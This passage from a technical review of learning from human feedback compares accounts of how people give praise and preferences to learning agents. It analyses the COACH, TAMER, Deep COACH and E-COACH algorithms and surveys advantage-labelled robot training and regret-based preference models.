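People didn't adapt by praising the reward-maximisers less. In the first version, planners received slightly more praise than trial-and-error learners for the steps before the house, but the difference was not detectable (p = 0.86). In the second, reward-maximisers received more praise for steps closer to the house. In the third, Ho and colleagues found no difference between the groups.

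This is strong evidence that people don't naturally use praise as an incentive. The trainers had been told that their bonus depended on the learner's final performance, and they had ten days to notice that the incentives weren't working. The experiment is less informative about the choice between correctness and advantage, because none of the six algorithms treated feedback as an advantage. One clue is that a forward step is normal for a dog that keeps pacing along the path, so a trainer reporting the advantage should have given little praise for it. Praise declined in all three versions, but only by about 0.01 to 0.03 a day.

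### Comparing the accounts with the results

Neither research team tested all of these accounts against each other. The table below is an interpretation of their published averages, comparing the sign each account predicts with the feedback people gave. The first three results come from the virtual-dog experiment, on a scale from −50 to +50. The last comes from the garden-path task, on a scale from −1 to +1.

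| | Detour after bad walks | Detour after more detours | Detour after good walks | Correct step after seven perfect days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people gave** | +9.8 | −18.3 | −10.8 | +0.43, falling |
| Advantage | + | 0 | − | 0 |
| Contrast with the last attempt | + | 0 | − | 0 |
| Optimal advantage | − | − | − | 0 |
| Fixed mark of correctness | − | − | − | +, steady |
| Mark against a rising standard | + | − | − | + |

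The advantage explains why people were kinder to an improving dog, but it doesn't explain the second and fourth columns. A dog that always takes the detour is doing what it usually does, so the advantage of its first step is zero. People gave that step −18.3, which differs from zero more clearly than the other two scores in the virtual-dog experiment.

The feedback could still be an advantage if trainers compare the dog's behavior with what they expect rather than with what they have seen. Trainers who punished the detour twice may have expected the dog to stop taking it, so a third detour would be worse than expected. But this would explain the praise for a perfect dog only if trainers expected that dog to get worse, even though they expected the mediocre dog to improve.

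A fixed optimal baseline does worse. It never produces praise, even for a dog that behaves perfectly. Adding a constant to every score would allow praise, but the detour would still get the same score in all three groups.

If people judge each action by a fixed standard of correctness, that explains why they kept praising a dog that knew the route and punished a dog stuck on the detour. It cannot explain why they scored the same detour differently depending on what came before. The evidence for that difference is stronger than the evidence that the +9.8 was praise.

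That leaves a mark of correctness whose standard rises as the learner improves. In the action-signalling formula, the teacher would replace the final target π∗ with the current lesson. For a bad dog, the lesson might be "keep off the green squares", so the detour counts as correct. Once the dog keeps off them, the lesson becomes "take the shortest route", and the same detour counts as wrong. This account gets all four signs right, but partly because no one has specified how high the standard should be for a given learner, so it can be adjusted to fit the results. It also doesn't explain why praise for the perfect dog fades.

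In their 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues say that their original model doesn't fully account for fading rewards or for the people who praised any step on the path. They suggest adding the teacher's beliefs about what the learner already knows. In their 2019 paper, they mention older experiments in which people took praise as a bad sign, and criticism as a good one, if they thought the teacher knew their ability. To capture this, they suggest letting feedback depend on the teacher's view of the learner's competence as well as on whether the action was right.

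Feedback can be a message and still be measured against a moving baseline. Ho and colleagues, including MacGlashan, argue in a 2017 paper that a learner can learn more from feedback if the teacher also takes account of the actions the learner didn't choose. They compare this to the game in which "warmer" and "cooler" guide a player towards a hidden target. "Warmer" is a message that the player is closer to the target than they were a moment ago.

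### A challenge from short-sighted learners

A later experiment seemed to contradict the finding that action-signalling learners are easier to teach. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 305 people who each trained three virtual dogs. Each dog walked along a row of four tiles with its house at the right-hand end. It started on the tile next to the house, and people had up to 40 steps to teach it to head home from every tile. An on-screen "brain scanner" showed the dog's current preferences.

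People succeeded with 56% of the dogs that used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, with γ, the weight on future feedback, set to zero. Success dropped to 51%, 42% and 28% as γ rose to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.9. With action-signalling dogs it was 35%, significantly lower than with the γ = 0 dogs (p = 0.01). All the dogs were equally teachable, since Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher would need the same number of steps for each type, about 11 on average.

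The drop in success as γ rises supports Ho's broader claim that people don't expect learners to plan for future praise. The poor result for action-signalling is the main challenge, but it seems to come more from how the dogs remember feedback than from how they interpret it. The dog has to visit the far tiles before it can learn what to do there, so the teacher first has to draw it away from the house and then undo that lesson.

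In an earlier version with the same title, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show that this action-signalling learner effectively adds up all the feedback an action has received. After three full rewards for going left, it needs more than three full punishments to cancel them. The short-sighted Q-learner gives 90% of the weight to the latest feedback, so one full punishment takes its score for going left from 0.999 to −0.80.

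The 2020 version also tested an action-signalling dog that averaged its feedback. This dog is also mathematically a short-sighted Q-learner, but each new piece of feedback counts for less as the dog gains experience.

| Learner | What it stores for each action | Success with live preview | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | Mostly the latest feedback | 51% | 47% |
| Action-signalling, averaging | The average of all feedback | 27% | 26% |
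| Action-signalling, adding | The sum of all feedback | 30% | 33% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | Mostly the latest feedback plus a forecast of later feedback | 22% | 25% |

Before people gave feedback, the preview showed them how it would change the dog's preferences. The first two learners both ignore the future and differ only in memory, yet people succeeded about twice as often with the one that forgets quickly. Judging by the group sizes, the 2021 paper reanalyses data from the people who had the live preview, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

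A learner that forgets quickly also suits a teacher whose standards change, because old praise doesn't interfere with new criticism. The teachers in this task did change their feedback. Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's feedback for each action on each tile, then used it to train simulated Q-learners. None of the 1,000 simulated learners per person learned the target behaviour, so the order of the feedback was essential. But the task forced teachers to change their feedback, so it is weak evidence of what they would do unprompted.

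### Trainers with different habits

These comparisons all average across people, who train in different ways. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers to teach a virtual dog to chase rats that came from different sides of the screen. Volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted 227 training sessions by whether the volunteer responded to right actions more than half the time, and likewise for wrong actions.

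In 125 sessions, users mostly rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones. In 93, they responded to both. Users mainly punished wrong actions in only six sessions, and in three they rarely responded at all.

Paid workers on Mechanical Turk behaved differently from the volunteers, responding to both right and wrong actions in 446 of 519 sessions (86%). The figure was between 83% and 88% whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, although Loftin and colleagues had expected users to punish a dog less readily than a snake or an inanimate object. The volunteers included computer science students and members of dog-training communities, so the difference may be due to who took part or to the workers being paid. The virtual-dog and garden-path experiments both used Mechanical Turk, so their participants may have punished more freely than other trainers would.

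These habits change what silence means. In Loftin and colleagues' model, a trainer judges whether an action was right, with some chance of error, and then decides whether to respond. Suppose a trainer who mainly rewards stays silent after 10% of the actions they think are right and 90% of those they think are wrong, and misjudges one action in twenty. Silence then follows 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about six. If the trainer mainly punishes, silence is evidence that the action was right.

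An advantage of zero predicts neutral feedback, but a neutral response can be a reprimand from one trainer and approval from another. An average near zero is also ambiguous, since it could come from a group that did nothing or one split between praise and punishment. Trainers can also change their habits during training. Someone who starts by rewarding right steps and later responds only to mistakes will give less and less praise for a step the dog has mastered, even if they never compare it with the dog's usual behaviour.

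## How can a learner be trained on feedback that moves with it?

People's feedback doesn't exactly match either the advantage or a fixed mark of correctness, but a training algorithm may not need it to. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the learner's action probabilities directly, learn the same thing on average whatever standard the trainer judges by, as long as that standard doesn't depend on the action the learner just took. MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on this property.

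### Why the trainer's standard cancels out

A policy has adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. MacGlashan and colleagues start from a formula that Sutton and colleagues derived in 1999, which gives the change in θ that raises the expected return fastest. For a single state, it is

∇ρ = Σ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a), summed over the actions,

where ρ is the expected return and ∇π(a | s) is the change in θ that makes action a more likely. Each action pulls the policy towards itself, and actions with a higher Q pull harder. In a longer task, the sum also runs over the states, weighted by how often the learner visits them.

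The learner can't calculate this sum because it tries only one action at a time. Instead, it draws an action from its own policy and applies

Δθ = α Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s),

where α is a small learning rate. Dividing by π(a | s) makes up for the fact that the learner tries some actions more often than others, so the average change over many tries follows the formula.

If the trainer subtracts the same number b from Q for every action in the state, the average change shifts by −αb Σ ∇π(a | s). This sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the average change stays the same. This holds whether b is V(s), which turns Q into the advantage, or a trainer's mistaken guess at V(s).

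In the three-action example, suppose the learner keeps a preference for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to its preference (the *softmax* rule). For the late learner, the middling action's preference changes by −0.36 on average (before multiplying by α), whether the trainer reports rewards or advantages. With rewards, tries of the middling action contribute +0.54 to this average and tries of the best action contribute −0.90. With advantages, the contributions are −0.32 and −0.04.

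Late in training, a trainer who reports rewards makes the middling action more likely each time the learner tries it, and the larger rewards for the best action have to outweigh this. Reporting advantages instead pushes the learner in the right direction every time. The average push is the same, but advantages give a much less noisy signal, which matters when a person may give only a few dozen pieces of feedback.

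### One COACH update at each stage

COACH is a simplified actor-critic algorithm. In the usual kind, the *actor* is the policy and the *critic* is a running estimate of V. After each step, the critic computes r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is how much better the step went than expected. If the critic's estimates are accurate, this equals the advantage on average. COACH drops the critic and uses the trainer's feedback f instead:

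Δθ = α f ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s).

With a softmax policy, this changes the chosen action's preference by αf(1 − π(a)) and the preference for every other action b by −αfπ(b). The table shows one update to each learner after it tries the middling action, using α = 0.05, the rate in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations. The middling action starts with a probability of 0.10 in every row.

| Learner | What the trainer reports | Feedback | New probability of the middling action |
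|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Advantage | +5.4 | 0.153 |
| Late | Advantage | −3.6 | 0.074 |
| Late | Reward | +6 | 0.160 |
| Late | A stale advantage from the early stage | +5.4 | 0.153 |

The fourth row does lasting harm, but the third, which looks similar, does not. A trainer who reports rewards also gives +10 for the best action, which corrects the error over time. When a stale +5.4 is mixed with up-to-date scores, the best action gets only +0.4, which is too little to offset it.

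Because of this cancellation, COACH can still work with many trainers whose feedback doesn't match the true advantage. In the virtual-dog experiment, people punished a step that the dog always took, although its advantage was zero. If they were equally harsh about every other step from that square, the average update would not change. If a trainer compares the learner's step with an earlier attempt, the effect of that comparison also cancels, because the trainer's memory of the attempt was formed before the learner acted.

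The trainer's habits may also matter less. Suppose one trainer gives +1 for right actions and ignores wrong ones, while another ignores right actions and gives −1 for wrong ones. The second trainer's feedback is 1 lower for every action, so COACH learns the same from both on average, even though silence means "wrong" from the first trainer and "right" from the second.

### Delays, button presses and long memories

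A person watching a robot can't score thirty decisions a second. In the real-time version of COACH, the trainer presses a button when something deserves comment, and the algorithm adds up quick repeated presses into stronger feedback. If the trainer does nothing, the feedback f is zero and the policy doesn't change. People usually react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are responding to, so the algorithm applies the feedback to what the learner did d steps earlier.

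It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running total that spreads feedback over a stretch of behaviour. At each step, the algorithm shrinks the total by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, and adds the newest action's term:

e ← λe + ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s), then θ ← θ + αfe.

Here s and a are the state and action from d steps ago. MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6, or about 0.2 seconds, on their robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With λ = 0.95, the credit an action receives halves roughly every 0.45 seconds. They used λ = 0.9999 for a separate button worth +4, so actions from two minutes earlier still received about 70% of full credit.

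Longer traces make COACH more sensitive to a mistaken standard. An action affects which states come next, so the standard the trainer applies in those states is no longer independent of the action. If the trainer is too generous at every step, a long trace credits the extra praise to actions that prolong the episode, and the learner can gain by taking longer than necessary. True advantages don't have this problem because they average to zero in every later state.

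### How one mild reward can undo a lesson

TAMER, the older method, treats feedback as a fixed value and learns to predict it. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes how the algorithm predicts a score ĥ(s, a) for each action a in state s and picks the action with the highest score. When the trainer gives feedback H, TAMER moves its prediction towards H by a fraction of the error H − ĥ(s, a). To handle delays, it divides the feedback among recent actions according to how likely each one is to have prompted it.

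A learner can choose a worse action when its stored scores date from different stages of learning. Suppose TAMER learned +5.4 for the middling action early on and +0.4 for the best action later, so it now chooses the middling one. If the trainer responds with −3.6 each time and each update closes a fifth of the gap between the stored score and that feedback, the score falls to 3.6, 2.2, 1.0 and then 0.1, so the learner needs four punishments before it goes back to the best action.

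Even praise can have this effect. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot with TAMER to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a large score. They then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for doing so, it moved forward.

The single reward was smaller than the score TAMER had predicted, so the prediction fell. If the predictions were 5 for staying and 4.5 for moving, a reward of 1 for staying could lower its prediction to 4.2, below the prediction for moving. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. The researchers designed this scenario to expose the fault in TAMER, so it doesn't show how often ordinary trainers would run into it. But trainers who praise less as a learner improves are giving this kind of mild reward.

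TAMER will choose well if its predictions keep up with changes in the trainer's feedback, because the action with the highest advantage is always the right one to choose. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, by Shah, Halpern and colleagues, makes this point about advantage, and it holds at both stages of the three-action example.

In practice, a learner trained on such feedback can learn quickly. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used a neural network to predict the trainer's feedback from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes after a practice session, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score over two games. But performance depended on how the algorithm divided delayed feedback among earlier actions. Poole and Lee report that the method did well when it spread credit evenly over actions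 taken 0.28 to 4 seconds before the feedback, and far worse with another delay curve.

### Three algorithms and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning using a simulated trainer. The learner had to cross an eight-by-five grid from one bottom corner to a goal in the other. The direct route ran through six forbidden squares, so the shortest permitted route took nine steps. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times and ended any episode that reached 1,000 steps.

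| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square, otherwise 0 | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Poor with no trace, reasonable but slower than Q-learning with λ = 0.9 |
| Action: as above, plus +1 for each correct move | Failed, because it went round in circles to avoid ending the episode | Slightly better than COACH | Did well |
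| Improvement: the exact advantage under the learner's current policy | Mostly poor, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor for about 10 episodes, and 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

Each kind of feedback suits a different algorithm, so it is unsurprising that each algorithm did best with the kind that suits it. The more useful result is that COACH coped with all three kinds of feedback once it had a trace. But a program calculated the improvement feedback from the learner's exact action probabilities, which human trainers can't see.

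Q-learning probably struggled largely because of how it chose actions. This version always took the action it valued most, unless there was a tie. An action the learner always takes has an advantage of zero, so the Q-learner would have received neutral feedback for almost everything it did, right or wrong. Advantage feedback can only guide a learner that varies its behaviour, as COACH's softmax policy does.

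The published update for the simulated version of TAMER adds αf to the stored score without first subtracting the prediction. A learner that follows this update keeps a running total of the feedback, so mild praise could never make it lose a behaviour. Unless the formula is a misprint, the 29% failure rate comes from a somewhat different algorithm from the one that failed on the robot.

### Training a TurtleBot

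The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It could drive forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. The trainer, one of the paper's co-authors, used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result.

Three of these were simple reactions to the ball: following it, hiding from it, and approaching it from afar but backing off when close. The trainer built the other two from parts. They got the robot to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder by teaching it, separately for each object, to approach and then turn away. They taught it to drive to the cylinder by luring it there with the ball, then pressing +4 to reward the whole trip. Afterwards the robot made the trip without the ball.

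TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the assembled ones. When the trainer moved on to the cylinder, TAMER forgot part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course, which fits the worry about storing feedback as a fixed score. The lure failed because TAMER had no way to reward a long stretch of behaviour. That failure points to the value of COACH's long trace, but it is little evidence about whether feedback is an advantage.

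The trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately gave less praise as behaviours took hold, so the study shows what a skilled user can do with it. The robot also used a shortcut that changes the action preferences directly instead of following the policy gradient. With a softmax policy, the shortcut gives the right update on average if the feedback is a true advantage. If the trainer judges actions against a different standard, the effect of that standard doesn't cancel out as it would with the policy gradient, so an ordinary trainer who was too generous or too harsh could have had more trouble.

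### When later rewards count for less

Four years later, Shah and colleagues found that the original COACH algorithm ignores the discount factor γ, so it gives an update at step 10 the same weight as one at the start. If the feedback is one-step reward, COACH behaves as if γ were 1.

They illustrate the problem with five states in a row and a learner that starts in the middle. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. The left route is worth 4 + 10γ, which is more than 10 only if γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5, the learner should go right, but COACH would still learn to go left.

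Their version, episodic COACH or E-COACH, counts the steps in each episode and multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. It starts a new trace with each episode and doesn't let the trace decay. Shah and colleagues prove that it converges for three kinds of feedback, and the arguments differ:

- If the trainer reports one-step reward, the trace adds up the later rewards that follow each action. The average update is then the same as that of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.
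- If the trainer gives 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one, the policy that collects the most marks is the one the trainer has in mind.
- If the trainer reports the advantage, feedback on later steps averages to zero, so the trace adds noise but doesn't change the average direction.

For reward feedback, they show convergence to a local optimum or a saddle point, which is a flat spot where learning can stall. They also expect the original COACH to converge under advantage feedback, so their objection applies mainly to trainers who give rewards or marks.

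The proof for correctness marks assumes that marks keep coming after the learner reaches its goal, so a learner that is always right earns 1 + γ + γ² and so on for ever. If marks stop at the goal, a nine-step route with γ = 0.99 earns about 8.6, while a learner that keeps stepping back and then forward again earns a mark every other step, which adds up to about 50. The same kind of loop made Q-learning fail under action feedback in the earlier simulation.

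Shah and colleagues then tested E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a ten-by-ten grid. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with rewards and struggled with advantages. The researchers have no proof that Q-learning should work with advantages. Changes in the policy alter the feedback, which alters the policy again, and the two have to stabilize together. The researchers suggest that gradually lowering the learning rate might help.

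They ran each algorithm only ten times, so their good result for Q-learning may not contradict the 14% failure rate that MacGlashan and colleagues reported. If 14% of runs fail, all ten will succeed about 22% of the time. The two studies also used different grids and settings. In 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still listed the link between how fast a training signal changes and how stable the learner remains as an unresolved problem.

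### Deep COACH and the problem of stored feedback

The original COACH relied on hand-designed image features. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced them with a neural network that learned from raw images from the video game Minecraft. They first trained part of the network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images, so human feedback only had to train the small remaining part.

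To get more from each button press, Deep COACH stores up to ten steps of behaviour leading to the press, together with the feedback. It then draws 16 of these stored stretches at random for each update. The policy will have changed since the trainer gave the feedback, so the algorithm multiplies each action's term by the ratio

π now(a | s) / π then(a | s).

This ratio corrects for how often the learner takes the action, but not for how the trainer would judge it now. In the three-action example, the early and late learners both take the middling action one time in ten, so the ratio is 1. The algorithm would apply the early feedback of +5.4 to the late learner at full strength, raising the action's probability from 0.10 to 0.153, as in the last row of the table of COACH updates. Deep COACH kept all its stored feedback, however old.

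The researchers also added a term that keeps the action probabilities close to equal. Without it, criticism hardly affects a softmax learner once an action's probability is close to 1. At a probability of 0.999, feedback of −3.6 changes the action's preference by 0.00018, compared with 0.162 at a probability of 0.1. Arumugam and colleagues saw the original COACH get stuck repeating one action regardless of feedback. Continuing to praise a mastered behaviour, as people did in the garden-path experiments, would make this more likely.

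Finally, Deep COACH always takes its most probable action, because trainers find it hard to judge an agent that mixes actions at random. Arumugam and colleagues accept that this departs from the theory. This choice also removes the protection against a mistaken standard. If the learner tries only one action in a state, it gets no feedback on other actions to offset a trainer who is too generous or too harsh.

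Two of the authors trained the agents. One task was to find a gold block in a room, and the other was to keep walking clockwise around the room's edge. Deep COACH learned both in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than a hundred pieces of feedback. A Deep TAMER agent also learned to reach the block reliably, though it needed more feedback before its behaviour began to change. It stopped often while patrolling, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered.

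Deep COACH also had lapses near the end of patrol training, cutting across the room. Arumugam and colleagues attribute them to a few updates from stored feedback that temporarily overwrote what the network had learned. Stale praise could cause the same lapses, and their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The comparison with Deep TAMER is only suggestive, because it rests on five runs of the first task and three of the second.

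### Keeping feedback current

Corrections have the same problem as praise. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes D-COACH, a separate method despite its name, in which the teacher tells a robot to do a little more or less of something. If the robot turns a wheel by 2 degrees and should turn it by 5, the teacher says "more" and the robot learns to aim for 3. If the robot kept training on that target after reaching 5, it would be pulled back toward 3, so D-COACH keeps only recent corrections. A later version, BD-COACH, learns to predict what the teacher would say about the robot's current action, so it can replace an old correction with an estimate of a new one.

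*Pref-GUIDE* turns people's scores into comparisons to remove the effect of their moving standard. It compares every pair in a group of ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, which gives 45 comparisons. Two clips count as equal if their scores differ by less than 5% of the full range. A reward model then learns from the comparisons. If the trainer's standard barely moves in five seconds, it cancels out of each comparison, whereas clips from opposite ends of a session would have been scored by different standards.

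Ji and Chen tested the method on agents that kept learning after their trainers left. With feedback from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, it beat a model fitted directly to the feedback scores in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it fell slightly behind in one game. A second version, in which the 50 people's reward models vote on each comparison, did best in every game.

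Performance dropped without the five-second limit. This is evidence that scores from different times are hard to compare, but the cause could be fatigue just as easily as rising expectations. The limit also can't remove every difference in scoring standard, because the agent's situation can change within five seconds.

### Advantages in robot training since 2025

Newer robot systems use advantages heavily, but software usually calculates them. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes take control to correct a mistake. A second model learns to forecast how many steps remain until success. An action's advantage is how much better the following steps went than the forecast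 implied.

The system labels each recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" and trains the robot to imitate all the actions, given their labels. When the robot is working, it always receives the positive label. This avoids the policy gradient, which is hard to compute for the kind of model that generates these movements.

In the three-action example, a threshold of zero makes the early learner's middling actions positive and its worst ones negative. A robot asked for a positive action then always picks the middling one. After each round of practice, the developers retrain the forecast on all the data so far and recompute the labels. If half the data came from the early learner and half from the improved one, the average would be 3.3 and the middling action would still be labeled positive, at +2.7. Its label turns negative once enough good attempts have raised the average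 above 6.

Recomputing keeps the labels up to date because the system stores what the robot did and whether it succeeded, and those facts don't change. The baseline still lags behind the learner because it averages over old and new data. However, Amin and colleagues always label human corrections positive, assuming that experts correct well, so a correction that helped a clumsy robot stays positive even after the robot performs better than the correction. They acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections.

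Training on this experience more than doubled how often per hour the robot succeeded at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. Amin and colleagues also report that training with the labels worked significantly better than training with a policy-gradient method on the same robot data, so the gain didn't come from the extra data alone.

*ROVE* (2026) applies the idea to humanoid robots and counts an action as positive only if its advantage is above the 70th percentile. This threshold acts like a trainer whose expectations rise, because as the recorded behaviour improves, an action needs a higher advantage to stay in the top 30%, even if nobody's opinion of the action changes.

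*HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collects data without a robot. A person performs the task with a handheld gripper while the current policy predicts what it would have done. When the person's actions and the policy's predictions differ enough, the person records a new demonstration from that point, so what people teach next depends on the learner's current weaknesses. On a table-clearing task, this produced better results than having people correct a robot as it worked, and collected data 5.63 times as fast.

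*HIL-UMI* uses "advantage" more loosely, to mean the predicted progress between two moments in a demonstration, and it treats elapsed time as progress. This doesn't measure whether an action is better than what the learner usually does. *HIL-UMI* updates the predictor and relabels the original demonstrations every round, but it marks all newly collected policy data as positive and keeps those labels in later rounds.

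## What are people comparing when they choose between two behaviours?

Chatbot developers mostly collect preference labels rather than praise and criticism. A choice between two behaviours has no zero point, so it doesn't directly show the rater's standard. Researchers have to guess which quantity the rater is comparing, then check how well that guess predicts the choices.

In a simulated delivery task, people's choices fitted regret (how far each behaviour fell short of the best possible) better than the sum of rewards, which is the usual assumption. A later driving study found that people's choices also shift a little with what they believe the learner can do.

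### Equal rewards, different progress

Researchers call a short stretch of behaviour a *segment*. The partial-return model puts each segment's sum of rewards, G, into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(G₁ − G₂).

The regret model uses the same formula with a different score:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(R₂ − R₁), where R = Σ [V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a)], summed over the segment's steps.

If actions have predictable results, the values of the states in between cancel out, leaving

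R = V∗(start) − [G + V∗(end)].

Regret is then the return that was possible at the start, minus what the segment earned and what is still possible at the end.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. The best possible return from any square is minus its distance from the goal. All three segments below last two steps.

| Segment | Distance from the goal | Sum of rewards | Regret |
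|---|---|---|---|
| A, towards the goal | 5, then 3 | −2 | 0 |
| B, away from the goal | 5, then 7 | −2 | 4 |
| C, towards the goal from further off | 9, then 7 | −2 | 0 |

At the start of segment B, the robot could have finished with −5. By the end, it has lost 2 points and will lose at least 7 more, so the best total it can reach is −9 and its regret is 4. The partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly between A and B, because the rewards in each segment sum to −2. The regret model predicts that 98% will choose A.

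The models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one segment in which a car speeds towards a brick wall and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards because the car hasn't hit anything yet, but the second has less regret. The models always agree if actions have predictable results and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Their differences therefore matter most when raters see only part of a long task.

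### The delivery van

Knox and colleagues compared the models using a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the trip. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick. Coins add $1 and roadblocks take away $1.

Mechanical Turk workers learned the rules by driving the van themselves. They then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for doing badly on a test of the rules, and another 35 because they preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable labels. Neither model can easily explain a preference for hitting sheep, so the second exclusion may make both models look more accurate than they would be with ordinary raters.

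The researchers had taught everyone the same rewards, so they could calculate each segment's sum of rewards and its regret. They measured each model's errors with cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 54% and 56% respectively. The regret model predicted choices better, but it left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

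A more flexible model of people's choices gives separate weights to the value of the starting state, the rewards along the way and the value of the final state. If the weight on rewards is set to 1, regret predicts weights of −1 for the starting state and +1 for the final state, while partial return predicts zero for both. The weights that best fitted people's choices were −0.53 and +0.94. People gave the final state almost as much weight as regret predicts, but gave the starting state only about half the predicted weight.

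The next table applies these weights, at their original scale, to the three grid segments. It also includes a model that adds the value of the final state to the rewards but ignores the starting state.

| What people compare | Choose A over B | Choose C over B | Choose A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Regret | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Rewards plus value of the final state | 98% | 50% | 98% |
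| The weights fitted to people | 78% | 67% | 64% |

A and C both contain only perfect moves, but the fitted weights favour A because it ends nearer the goal. People seem to have judged both how well the van drove and how good a position it reached.

Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from training sets of different sizes and worked out the best policy for each. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. With about 180 or more labels, both models always produced a near-optimal policy. With between 18 and 90 labels, the regret model did so more often than the other model.

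The partial-return model did this well only after the researchers collected extra labels to help it. With only the first batch of labels, it always did worse than random driving. The extra pairs included some in which only one segment ended a trip and some in which the two segments ended at different times.

The regret model requires the best possible values for a reward function that is still being learned, so the researchers had to approximate them, and training was slower and less stable.

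### What endless labels would reveal

A preference model is *identifiable* if unlimited labels generated by it would always be enough to determine which policies are best. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial-return model sometimes isn't, so an algorithm may be unable to find the best policies even when raters compare partial returns without error.

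One of their examples is a choice between a safe option worth 0 points and a bet that loses 10 points half the time. The bet is worth taking if a win is worth 11 points, but not if it is worth 9. Raters who choose the larger sum of rewards give the same labels in both cases, because they prefer a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. Raters who judge by regret prefer the bet when a win is worth 11, even if they see it lose, and prefer the safe option when a win is worth 9, so you can tell from their labels whether to bet.

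Some randomness in raters' choices would help in that example, because the partial-return model assumes that people choose the larger sum more reliably when the gap is bigger. But randomness doesn't help when an algorithm has to decide whether each step is good or bad. If the robot in the grid gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, all three segments would sum to +2 instead of −2, and the partial-return model would predict the same choices. But the best policy would change, because a robot that gains points for every step should never reach the goal.

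These proofs are about which labels would be most informative, not how people choose. Knox and colleagues keep the two questions separate and argue that regret would give more informative labels and also better describes how people choose.

### A baseline that doesn't move

The regret model's baseline is the best possible behaviour, which stays the same as the learner improves. Evidence for the model therefore supports the idea that people judge how good a decision was, but not that their labels change with the learner's progress.

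The delivery experiment couldn't have detected whether people's labels depend on a learner's progress, because nothing in it was learning. The researchers sampled segments from a list of every possible three-step route, so participants had no series of improving attempts to compare each segment with.

The results are also compatible with the virtual-dog experiment. The same person could praise a dog against a rising standard and still choose between two segments as if the standard were fixed, because a standard that rises equally for both segments doesn't affect the choice.

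### Training a policy directly from choices

If raters do compare behaviour with the best possible, a developer can train a policy from their choices without a reward model. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a learner for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. In that setting, the best policy satisfies

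A∗(s, a) = α log π∗(a | s),

where α sets how much variety is worth. An action's optimal advantage is therefore just a rescaled logarithm of how likely the best policy is to take it. Replacing the advantages in the regret model with these logarithms, and leaving out discounting, gives

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(α Σ₁ log π(a | s) − α Σ₂ log π(a | s)),

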